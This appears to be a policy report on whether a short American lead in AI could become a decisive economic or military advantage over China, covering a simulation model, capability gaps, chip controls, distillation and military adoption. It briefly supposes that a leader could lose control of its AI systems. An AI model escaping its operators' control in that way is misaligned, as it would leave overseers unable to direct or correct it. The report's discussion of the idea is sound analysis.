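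In the condition βρ > a₁a₂, the left side measures the strength of a loop in which wider use improves AI and better AI gets wider use, and the right side measures the tendency of both gaps to close. Suppose that hardware is plentiful, a₁ and a₂ are both −0.2, and the technology and deployment gaps start equal. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, less than the 0.04 on the right, and the gaps shrink by 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gaps grow by 10 per cent a year.

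The gaps are logarithms, so a gap in income that grows by 10 per cent a year doubles in seven years, turning a twofold lead into a fourfold one. The lead is sixteenfold after 14 years and 256-fold after 21. In the case where the gap closes, a fourfold lead shrinks to twofold in seven years. A modest difference in the strength of the loop can therefore determine whether a first-mover advantage is temporary or decisive.

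Scarce hardware slows this loop but creates another, in which higher income buys more hardware, which allows wider use and faster learning. If a₁ is −0.2, a₃ is −0.25 and μ is 0.05, the leader pulls away only if β is above 0.8. If μ doubles to 0.1, that threshold falls to 0.3. A shortage of chips can thus protect the leader if it can afford to build capacity much faster than the follower.

### What 4,000 simulations found

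Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew each at random from a wide range, with every value equally likely. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, spread over the four lengths of head start and the two speeds of capital adjustment.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on itself (a₁) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; estimates of an intelligence explosion |
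| Deployment gap's effect on itself (a₂) | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| Hardware gap's effect on itself (a₃) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip plants and data centres |
| Reinvestment in hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending from about today's level to wartime mobilisation |
| Learning from use (β) and wider use of better AI (ρ) | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |

In about 21 per cent of the runs, the gap was the kind that closes. In another 28 per cent, it was the kind that grows, but the leader's income was less than 100 times the follower's after 20 years. In the remaining 51 per cent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's in that time. If the two blocs began equal, a 100-fold lead would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades.

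| Head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of runs in which the gap closed. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive a₁. The hardware loop drove 80 of the other 82. The loop between use and improvement drove only two, largely because hardware soon limited the growth in AI use. Runs with a positive a₁ took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others generally took longer.

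These shares are not real-world probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters. The range for a₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight are positive, and in this model every positive value makes the gap grow. That choice alone accounts for most of the runs that diverge. About 1,500 runs should have had a negative a₁, and only 82 of those, roughly one in eighteen, reached a hundredfold gap. The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. When a₁ and a₂ are both negative, their product is at most 0.108, and the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is larger than that about 65 per cent of the time.

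The word "decisive" can also mislead. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years, so the follower would still be a formidable rival.

Sytsma calculates his upper limit for a₁ from the current rate of AI software progress, a doubling about every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it would matter for the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain, which gives about 0.5. But the calculation covers only the case in which the leader alone automates AI research. If China's laboratories did so a few months after America's, the leader might keep much less of the gain.

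The model also misapplies its calculation of how fast the technology gap would grow, because it multiplies that speed by the size of the gap. As a result, the gap grows more slowly than the calculation supports while it is small, and more than twice as fast once the leader's technology is ten times better.

### What can the follower do?

Sytsma also tested whether either of two policies could prevent a hundredfold gap if a follower adopted it once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

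| What drives the gap | Policy | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-reinforcing technology | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Other loops | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Other loops | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

The percentages show how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20. Where technology reinforced itself, even strong denial worked only about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, and much less often if the follower waited. It delayed the gap by little more than a year. Sytsma concludes from results like these that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength.

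That conclusion fits the intelligence-explosion runs better than the others. In the others, strengthening full-stack denial at the same late moment raised its success rate from 30 to 93 per cent, though this is based on only about 80 runs. Denial also failed against self-reinforcing technology partly because of how Sytsma set up the test. The medium version lowers a₁ by just 0.04, which is rarely enough to make it negative because its initial value is drawn from a range that extends up to 0.5.

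It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. American controls on chip exports to China restrict the follower, so in this model they would tend to preserve the gap. A follower could restrict the leader's chips and construction only if it controlled something the leader could not easily replace.

### The assumption that AI can replace every worker

In Sytsma's main model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so no job needs a person and a country short of workers can run more AI instead. In an earlier study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) treated this as one of two extremes, with AI agents that work on their own and copy themselves at one end and AI that only assists people at the other.

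Even a small share of work that must be done by humans could severely limit how far AI raises output. Suppose that a tenth of the labour behind every product has to be human, and AI does the other nine-tenths. Output per person can then rise at most tenfold, however good or plentiful the AI becomes. To open a hundredfold gap, the leader would also have to make the remaining human work far more productive. That work might include repairing old machinery, inspecting a building or giving legal approval.

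An appendix to the RAND report relaxes the assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. Additional AI contributes less while people still do much of the work, but this effect fades as AI use grows. The appendix covers only cases where AI and people can replace each other fairly easily. If each is of little use without the other, the same formula gives the opposite result, and additional AI contributes less and less. Whether a decisive advantage is possible therefore depends largely on whether the last human tasks disappear or become bottlenecks.

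Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends both on how skilled each AI agent is and on whether agents can coordinate with each other. A system might match a good accountant on every test and still be unable to replace an accounting firm.

Other simplifications probably exaggerate divergence. The model keeps its rates constant, but a large gap might make copying more rewarding. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the leader's advantage could stop growing at a high level. The model also includes no explicit trade in goods between the two blocs, so the follower cannot get richer by using the leader's products. Finally, it assumes every AI system does what its operators intend, but a leader that lost control of its AI might also lose its economic lead.

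The model is most useful for showing that a decisive economic advantage does not require an intelligence explosion, and for identifying what to measure. It is much weaker evidence that such an advantage is likely.

### What the economy shows so far

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the AI boom has raised American GDP by about 0.6 per cent. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. This is 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports account for about one percentage point of that, so the construction boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The rest of the effect comes from higher share prices, which encourage people to spend.

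These figures measure the effect of spending on AI and exclude any gains from using it. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model and warns on the project page *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses and may understate some effects.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

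Some economists already see larger gains. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies entered a "harvest phase". According to this theory, firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before they see much gain. Both accounts can fit the same data, because a rise in productivity does not show what caused it.

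The loop from income to hardware is easier to observe. RAND's range for reinvestment corresponds to spending 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, and today's 2.5 per cent is well within it. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that spending on the construction boom will average 3.63 per cent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

But in the model the leader pays for hardware out of income AI has already produced, whereas much of today's spending is a bet on future income. Wachter and Wachter point out in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. They calculate that the spending makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7 times. Investors may be expecting such a boom, but that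 is not evidence that the loop is working.

This evidence does not rule out a later takeoff, since in the example with squared output the ratio between the two countries also barely moved for the first 20 years. But the present effects are too small to show that an American lead in AI, which most estimates put at months, is turning into a growing economic lead over China. Furman doubts that the race will have a single winner and expects being first to matter only in some areas, according to *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026).

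### From output to arms

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage is not the same as the power to coerce. A government has to tax or borrow, choose designs, build factories, produce weapons and train people or software to use them before higher output gives it a stronger army, and its rival can respond at every stage.

The follower could respond by spending a larger share of its smaller economy on its armed forces. After 30 years in the growth example, the leader has an output of 10 and the follower 2.9. If the leader spends 3 per cent on its armed forces, the follower can match it by spending about 10.5 per cent. That would be a heavy burden, but a country that felt threatened could bear it for a time. At a hundredfold gap, the follower could not match the leader, whose 3 per cent would be three times the follower's entire output.

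Arsenals also change more slowly than budgets. Suppose two countries each have weapons worth 10 units, retire a tenth of them every year and spend 1 unit a year on replacements. If one country doubles its spending and new weapons arrive immediately, its arsenal is only 27 per cent larger than its rival's after three years and 41 per cent after five. Construction adds delay. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

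The current AI boom may not be expanding the industries that a long war would need. Furman reports that US spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell by 22 per cent in the past year while data centres boomed. A data centre that runs commercial models can also be used to plan military operations or search for software flaws, but it cannot produce missiles or ships. If robots could build more robots and factories within a year, as Davidson expects after AGI, a country could turn an economic lead into weapons much faster. Until then, a country that suddenly gained an economic lead would have better software well before it had a larger arsenal.

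## How big is the American lead over China, and how long do such leads last?

The size of the lead matters because turning better AI into a larger economy or new weapons takes time. Most measurements from mid-2026 put the best American models four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Chinese developers have usually matched a given American model within about that time, but American companies have kept an overall lead for years by releasing a better model before then.

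### Months between the best models

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the group, American companies built every model that topped the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Newer scores from Epoch AI, which run to August 2026, suggest that the delay has been shrinking. Each Chinese model below set a national record when it came out.

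| Chinese model | Released | Score | Best American score at the time | Gap in points | Months since an American model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146 | 150 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 155 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 154 | 162 | 8 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157 | 162 | 5 | 4 |

These delays are rough because Epoch's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 runs from 155 to 160, and the best American score takes about four months to rise five points. The figures also predate a jump in American scores. In November Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, so the gap may now be wider than it was in July.

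The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has found somewhat longer delays. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. In July, CAISI (2026) likened GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, which implies a delay of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 resembled an American model only four months older.

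The evidence on hacking is mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, describes a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

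Two months later, the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer [held]" in cybersecurity, according to a joint investigation by two committees of Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that an American developer tested Z.ai's newest model in September and found it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier.

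The committees want tougher policy, and the unnamed developer probably competes with Z.ai. But UK AISI has also found that the gap in hacking ability between the best closed models and open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download, is narrowing. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

A model well behind the frontier can also be used to do harm. The committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn.

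### Why released models may misstate the gap

The choice of test can change the estimated American lead by half a year. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found it eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some of them were not public, so developers had less chance to train on the questions. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100, but only 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages.

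Gaps stated as percentages can mislead, because two models can both score close to 100 per cent on an easy test even if one is far better at hard work. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the difference in performance had fallen to about 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, is more cautious and says Chinese models are weaker at demanding reasoning and using software tools.

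Release dates cause a different problem, because outsiders can only compare models that companies let them use. American companies sometimes keep their strongest models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Chinese companies have begun to do so too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's files by two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. If an American company used a model privately for three months before release and its Chinese rival waited only two weeks, a four-month gap between their public releases would mean a real gap of six and a half months.

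### Computing power and electricity

The difference in training computation looks much larger than the difference in scores. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used about 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, roughly 16 times as many. Kimi scored only about five points lower than GPT-5 in that dataset. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored only two points higher than Kimi, though its training may have used more than 100 times as many operations. Epoch labels both American estimates speculative.

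These figures have two possible explanations, and both could be true. Chinese developers may be more efficient, in which case limiting their access to chips will achieve less than American officials hope. Or they may save computing power by copying work that American companies have already paid for, in which case they would struggle to take the lead. A single training run is also a poor guide to a country's total computing capacity, which developers need for experiments and for serving customers.

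China's chips are still a weakness. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that the country needs to catch up in high-end processors. According to Yu, China has built a lot of computing capacity, but its chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

China has the advantage in electricity supply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American capacity barely grew. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would.

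### What the export rules now cover

The United States has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 a rule aimed at this practice took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in an announcement by BIS (2026), said that remote access should not let companies get around the controls on physical shipments. The law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists several changes:

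- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or to companies with a Chinese parent. Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo face the same restriction.
- They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where American officials fear that buyers will pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier reports the sale.
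- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved company falls outside the controls.

Early evidence suggests the rule could slow Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who say the company's usual six-month gap between major releases could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.ai hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the rule could push it into 2027. These are predictions from anonymous sources, made a week after the rule took effect.

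The argument against relying on chip controls is that a determined rival can find substitutes. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could make adequate AI chips with its existing, older manufacturing process. He estimated that Huawei's chips offered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, a gap that a rich state could close by spending more. Z.ai has also looked for savings in model design, and in late November it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times its size. But if Moonshot's expectations are right, Chinese substitutes were still inadequate more than two years after Aschenbrenner wrote.

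### A lead in time and a gap in capability

The gap in ability between two countries is roughly the leader's lead in months multiplied by the speed of progress. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lead equals a gap of 7 points. If progress became three times as fast, the same lead would equal 21 points. But if the follower sped up too and cut the lead to two months, the gap would return to 7 points.

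Progress has already accelerated once. Before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, the best score rose by only about 6 points a year. A seven-month delay meant a gap of 3.5 points at that pace, compared with about 8 at the newer pace.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between November 2025 and May 2026, China seemed to be catching up by time, as its delay fell from seven months to five, but falling behind by score, as the gap in points doubled.

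Epoch AI finds the same thing for open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average, and 8 points behind. At the average pace, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months. Scores jump when companies release new models, so a short delay can span a large improvement.

### Aschenbrenner's claim that months could be decisive

The strongest claims about a short lead assume that progress will be far faster than it is today. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that an intelligence explosion would come soon and take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within months. Vast numbers of automated scientists would then work on weapons and could achieve decades of military progress in a few years.

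He compares the result to the 1991 war against Iraq. He estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and notes that it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided war, even against a state with nuclear weapons. In his fastest scenario, a lead of a few months might be enough.

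Military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as usual to turn a six-month lead into a 20-year advantage, and 120 times as fast if the lead were two months. Software might improve that fast, but aircraft and missiles also need factories and tests. Aschenbrenner seems to recognise this, since his examples for the shortest leads rely heavily on things that need little manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces.

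The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a system that outmatches today's AI need not outmatch a close follower's. Aschenbrenner writes mostly about defeating "pre-superintelligence militaries", but a rival six months behind might soon have superintelligence too. Even if an American system could break into every Chinese military network as it stands today, a Chinese system a few months behind might already have found and repaired most of the same flaws.

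The value of a lead therefore depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible before the follower reaches a similar level. If the leader needs nine months to build the decisive weapon but is only six months ahead, the follower will have its own superintelligence before the weapon is ready. A cyberattack that takes a week would fit within the same lead, but it would have to work almost completely at the first attempt, because a rival that kept its data centres would soon catch up.

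Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its AI, but a country only two months ahead would fall behind if it did.

### Kokotajlo's argument for slower progress

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive lead might not require a sudden explosion. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI sped up progress that much, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

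He then explained how one project might get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that others make public. The project with the most secrets therefore has more to work with than any single rival, and its lead grows as it makes more secret discoveries. Spies would steal some of these secrets, but Kokotajlo did not expect spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

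Critics doubted that a project could afford to keep its discoveries to itself, because in a fast-growing economy, companies that sold their inventions would soon have far more money for computing power. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project. Others questioned the comparison with past states. One critic argued that if the Germany of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, its tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of that time could not supply them. A single company with technology 30 years ahead of its time would depend even more on the ordinary economy around it.

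Kokotajlo later concluded that his argument contained a big mistake, so the 30 per cent figure deserves little weight. His point about secrecy is still useful. American companies now sell access to most of their best models, which gives followers something to copy, but an intelligence explosion would give those companies a strong reason to stop selling it.

### Is progress speeding up?

Epoch AI dates the last clear acceleration on its index to April 2024, when the pace of progress rose by 90 per cent. China kept up with it. DeepSeek had a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's first one four months after OpenAI released a preview in September 2024. This is only mildly reassuring for followers, because the acceleration came from a new method that others could copy. An acceleration that came from AI doing the leader's research would be harder to match.

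There are signs that progress inside the leading companies has accelerated further. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict unseen samples of the company's own code. The evaluation organisation METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Based on the usual relationship between computing power and error, the decline should have slowed. But one company's prediction error does not measure general ability, so the gap with China need not have grown sevenfold.

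Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave part of a possible explanation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent capability gains. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. If the same is true of other American companies, China's disadvantage in training compute is smaller than Epoch's estimates suggest.

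Kaplan's account suggests both a weakness and a strength in the American lead. A government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than it can stop a single employee from taking an algorithm to a rival. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Chip controls may therefore do more to stop China from making its own discoveries than from copying American ones.

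### How leads leak

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. In the second group they list smuggled chips, training on the outputs of American models, purchased practice tasks for training, spying, and researchers who return home. Chinese engineers can also use American models to help with their own research. They think the training on outputs, known as distillation, deserves the most attention, because it probably matters a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

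To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Distilling an American model is cheap because the company that built it has already paid for the trial and error that produced the good answers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers did this through networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that the practice could undercut the chip controls.

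American companies can slow distillation by detecting such accounts and closing them. The Business Times reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. A company can also prevent distillation almost entirely by keeping a model private, but it gives up the revenue the model would have earned. Even then, a rival may catch up by other means, as Z.ai apparently did with Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

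Theft could close the gap much faster. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal their main algorithms. China could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. If it stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it would gain in a day what might otherwise take months, and could then start its own intelligence explosion. Better security would make theft harder, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much has already been stolen.

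Other leaks are harder to stop. Companies can publish less, but a new product still shows rivals what is possible and which direction to try. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and American companies, including OpenAI, have released several. Researchers who change jobs or go home take their experience with them. A government could restrict their movement, but that might also drive away some of the foreign talent its laboratories depend on.

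American developers have an interest in how governments respond. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked in July for tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Tighter controls would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Its claim could still be right, and the delay at Z.ai offers some support for it, but neither the claim nor the delay shows how much of China's progress comes from copying.

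That share would matter most if the United States chose to slow down, for example to make its AI safer. If Chinese developers depended mainly on American models, they would slow down too, and much of the lead would survive. If they depended mainly on their own research, a six-month lead would disappear after about six months. China's current lag could be the same in both cases, so tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the lag's length is the wrong thing to ask about.

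## What must a state do to turn better AI into military power?

A lead of four to eight months in AI models gives a state no military advantage until its armed forces use those models, which can take much longer than the lead itself. If a country's companies are six months ahead of a rival's but its soldiers use year-old models, those soldiers have AI six months behind what anyone in the rival country can buy. Faster delivery solves only part of the problem, because units also have to change how they fight.

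### From a company's model to a fighting unit

Suppose an American company releases a model that is unusually good at planning fuel and ammunition deliveries to scattered army units. The army first needs access through a contract that permits military use. Negotiations can stall over what the company forbids, as they did with Anthropic in 2026.

The army also needs secure computing. It cannot enter its supply plans into a public website, so the model has to run on machines inside classified networks. An official also has to sign an "authorisation to operate", a formal judgement that the system is secure enough. Offices do not always accept each other's authorisations, so the same software may go through several reviews.

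Then the model needs data on where the fuel is, which trucks work and which roads are open. Different services and commands keep these records in separate systems and may refuse to share them. In a May 2021 memorandum, the Pentagon told the services and commands to catalogue their data. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) repeated the instruction in an AI strategy signed by Hegseth, and gave them 30 days to hand over the catalogues.

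Testers must check whether the plans still make sense when half the reports are missing or an enemy has planted false ones. A company serving civilian customers has little reason to run such tests. Testers must also repeat much of this work after each update, because a new version may behave differently. To put the software in every brigade after a successful trial, officials must find money in a budget drawn up a year or more earlier, and the software may be out of date when the money arrives.

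Officers must learn when to overrule the software, and units have to keep training because people move to new posts. Even then, the brigade is only doing its old job faster. If it can plan in minutes instead of a day, the brigade could also spread out more widely and move its supply dumps every night, making its units and supplies harder to hit. That would take new doctrine, more drivers, perhaps fewer staff officers, and a lot of rehearsal. Most of the military gain probably comes from this last step, which is also the hardest to rush.

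### When does the first mover keep its advantage?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. On this theory, the first mover keeps its advantage as long as rivals cannot afford the innovation or make those changes.

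| | Rivals catch up quickly if | The first mover stays ahead if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The equipment is cheap, or is mostly software | Each unit is very expensive, like an aircraft carrier |
| Origin | Businesses want it too, as with railways | Only armed forces use it, as with stealth |
| Organisational change | It fits existing jobs | It threatens senior officers' status or a force's idea of its main task |

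The need for organisational change can also put the first mover at a disadvantage. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at fighting with battleships and at first valued carriers mainly because their aircraft could spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy this and failed.

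Horowitz described two possible futures for military AI. If the important military uses remain similar to commercial ones, AI will spread quickly, and forces with software of similar quality may compete on numbers again. If the important uses have no commercial counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, a leading state could stay ahead for longer.

Events since 2018 have mostly favoured the first of these, because the Pentagon now runs versions of the models that companies sell to everyone. Horowitz expected algorithms to need far less computing power once companies had trained them. That has proved less accurate, because AI agents that work on a problem for hours can be expensive to run, which helps states with many data centres.

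His warnings about organisations still apply. Project Maven met little resistance inside the armed forces because software that sorts drone video does not threaten pilots' careers. By contrast, the US Navy declined to fund an armed successor to the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The Navy instead bought a drone tanker to refuel crewed aircraft.

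Horowitz wrote mainly about AI built for narrow tasks. He thought AGI would end the race only if the first country to build it could make its lead permanent, and he doubted that anyone would get that far ahead before others caught up.

### How electricity reached armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change military power through many separate applications and through higher industrial output, and that the largest effects arrive late. A lagging state that buys a generator still has to electrify its army. They therefore dispute the idea that civilian technology quickly narrows the gap between armed forces.

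| Use of electricity | First military use | Widespread use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | British fleet, 1900 | British navy, 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio in aircraft | End of the First World War, 1916–18 | German air force, 1938 | About 20 years |
| Electric firing of naval guns | British navy, early 1870s | Half of the British battle fleet, 1914 | About 40 years |
| Electrically powered army guns | 1950s | US forces in Vietnam, 1960s | About 10 years |

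The last case is weak evidence of delay, since armies may have had little need for electric guns before the 1950s. The other cases match what happened in factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole floor. The full effect did not reach American manufacturing until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

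Armed forces also had to reorganize to use radio. The US Navy could have used it from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because captains used to commanding their ships independently did not want orders from shore. Even experts misjudged radio. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that it had "no military usefulness whatever", while others expected electric death rays. If AI is similar, forecasts that focus on autonomous weapons may miss larger effects in communications or logistics.

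Ding and Dafoe also argue that how much a state benefits from a new technology depends on the strength of its civilian industry. Russian forces pioneered radio jamming in 1904, yet ten years later one of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia depended on foreign electrical equipment and had too few engineers. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness is a less convincing explanation for its poor communications.

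For AI, this implies that a large supply of competent engineers matters more than a few star researchers. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and suggest that, if it follows the same timetable as electricity, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that one case proves little and that societies may now adopt new technologies faster. The contrast between Britain and Russia is also a poor guide to the United States and China, because both have large AI industries. It is more useful for considering how far those two might pull ahead of other countries.

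### What the Pentagon ordered in 2026

Hegseth's strategy comes close to applying the lesson of the factories. It tells the department to redesign its procedures as if today's AI had existed when they were first written, and it sets short deadlines for most of the steps in getting a model to a military unit.

| Step | Order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Put "any lawful use" terms in contracts for AI services | 180 days |
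| Data | Justify any refusal to share data with the Pentagon's AI office | 7 days |
| Updates | Deploy the latest models | 30 days after public release |
| Doctrine | Name someone in each service and combatant command to lead AI integration | 30 days |
| Seven leading projects | Demonstrate a first version with its intended users | 6 months |

Among the seven projects, Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil is meant to give commercial models to all three million department staff. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. Waivers could save months of paperwork, but if the board waives a test, the army may not discover a flaw until the weapon is used in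 battle.

The strategy gives no spending total. Nearly all the AI money in the fiscal 2027 request would go to infrastructure, and only about 1 per cent to projects that automate particular kinds of work. That 1 per cent understates the effort to change how people work, because other budgets pay for training and exercises. Still, the plan would expand computing much faster than anyone could redesign the work.

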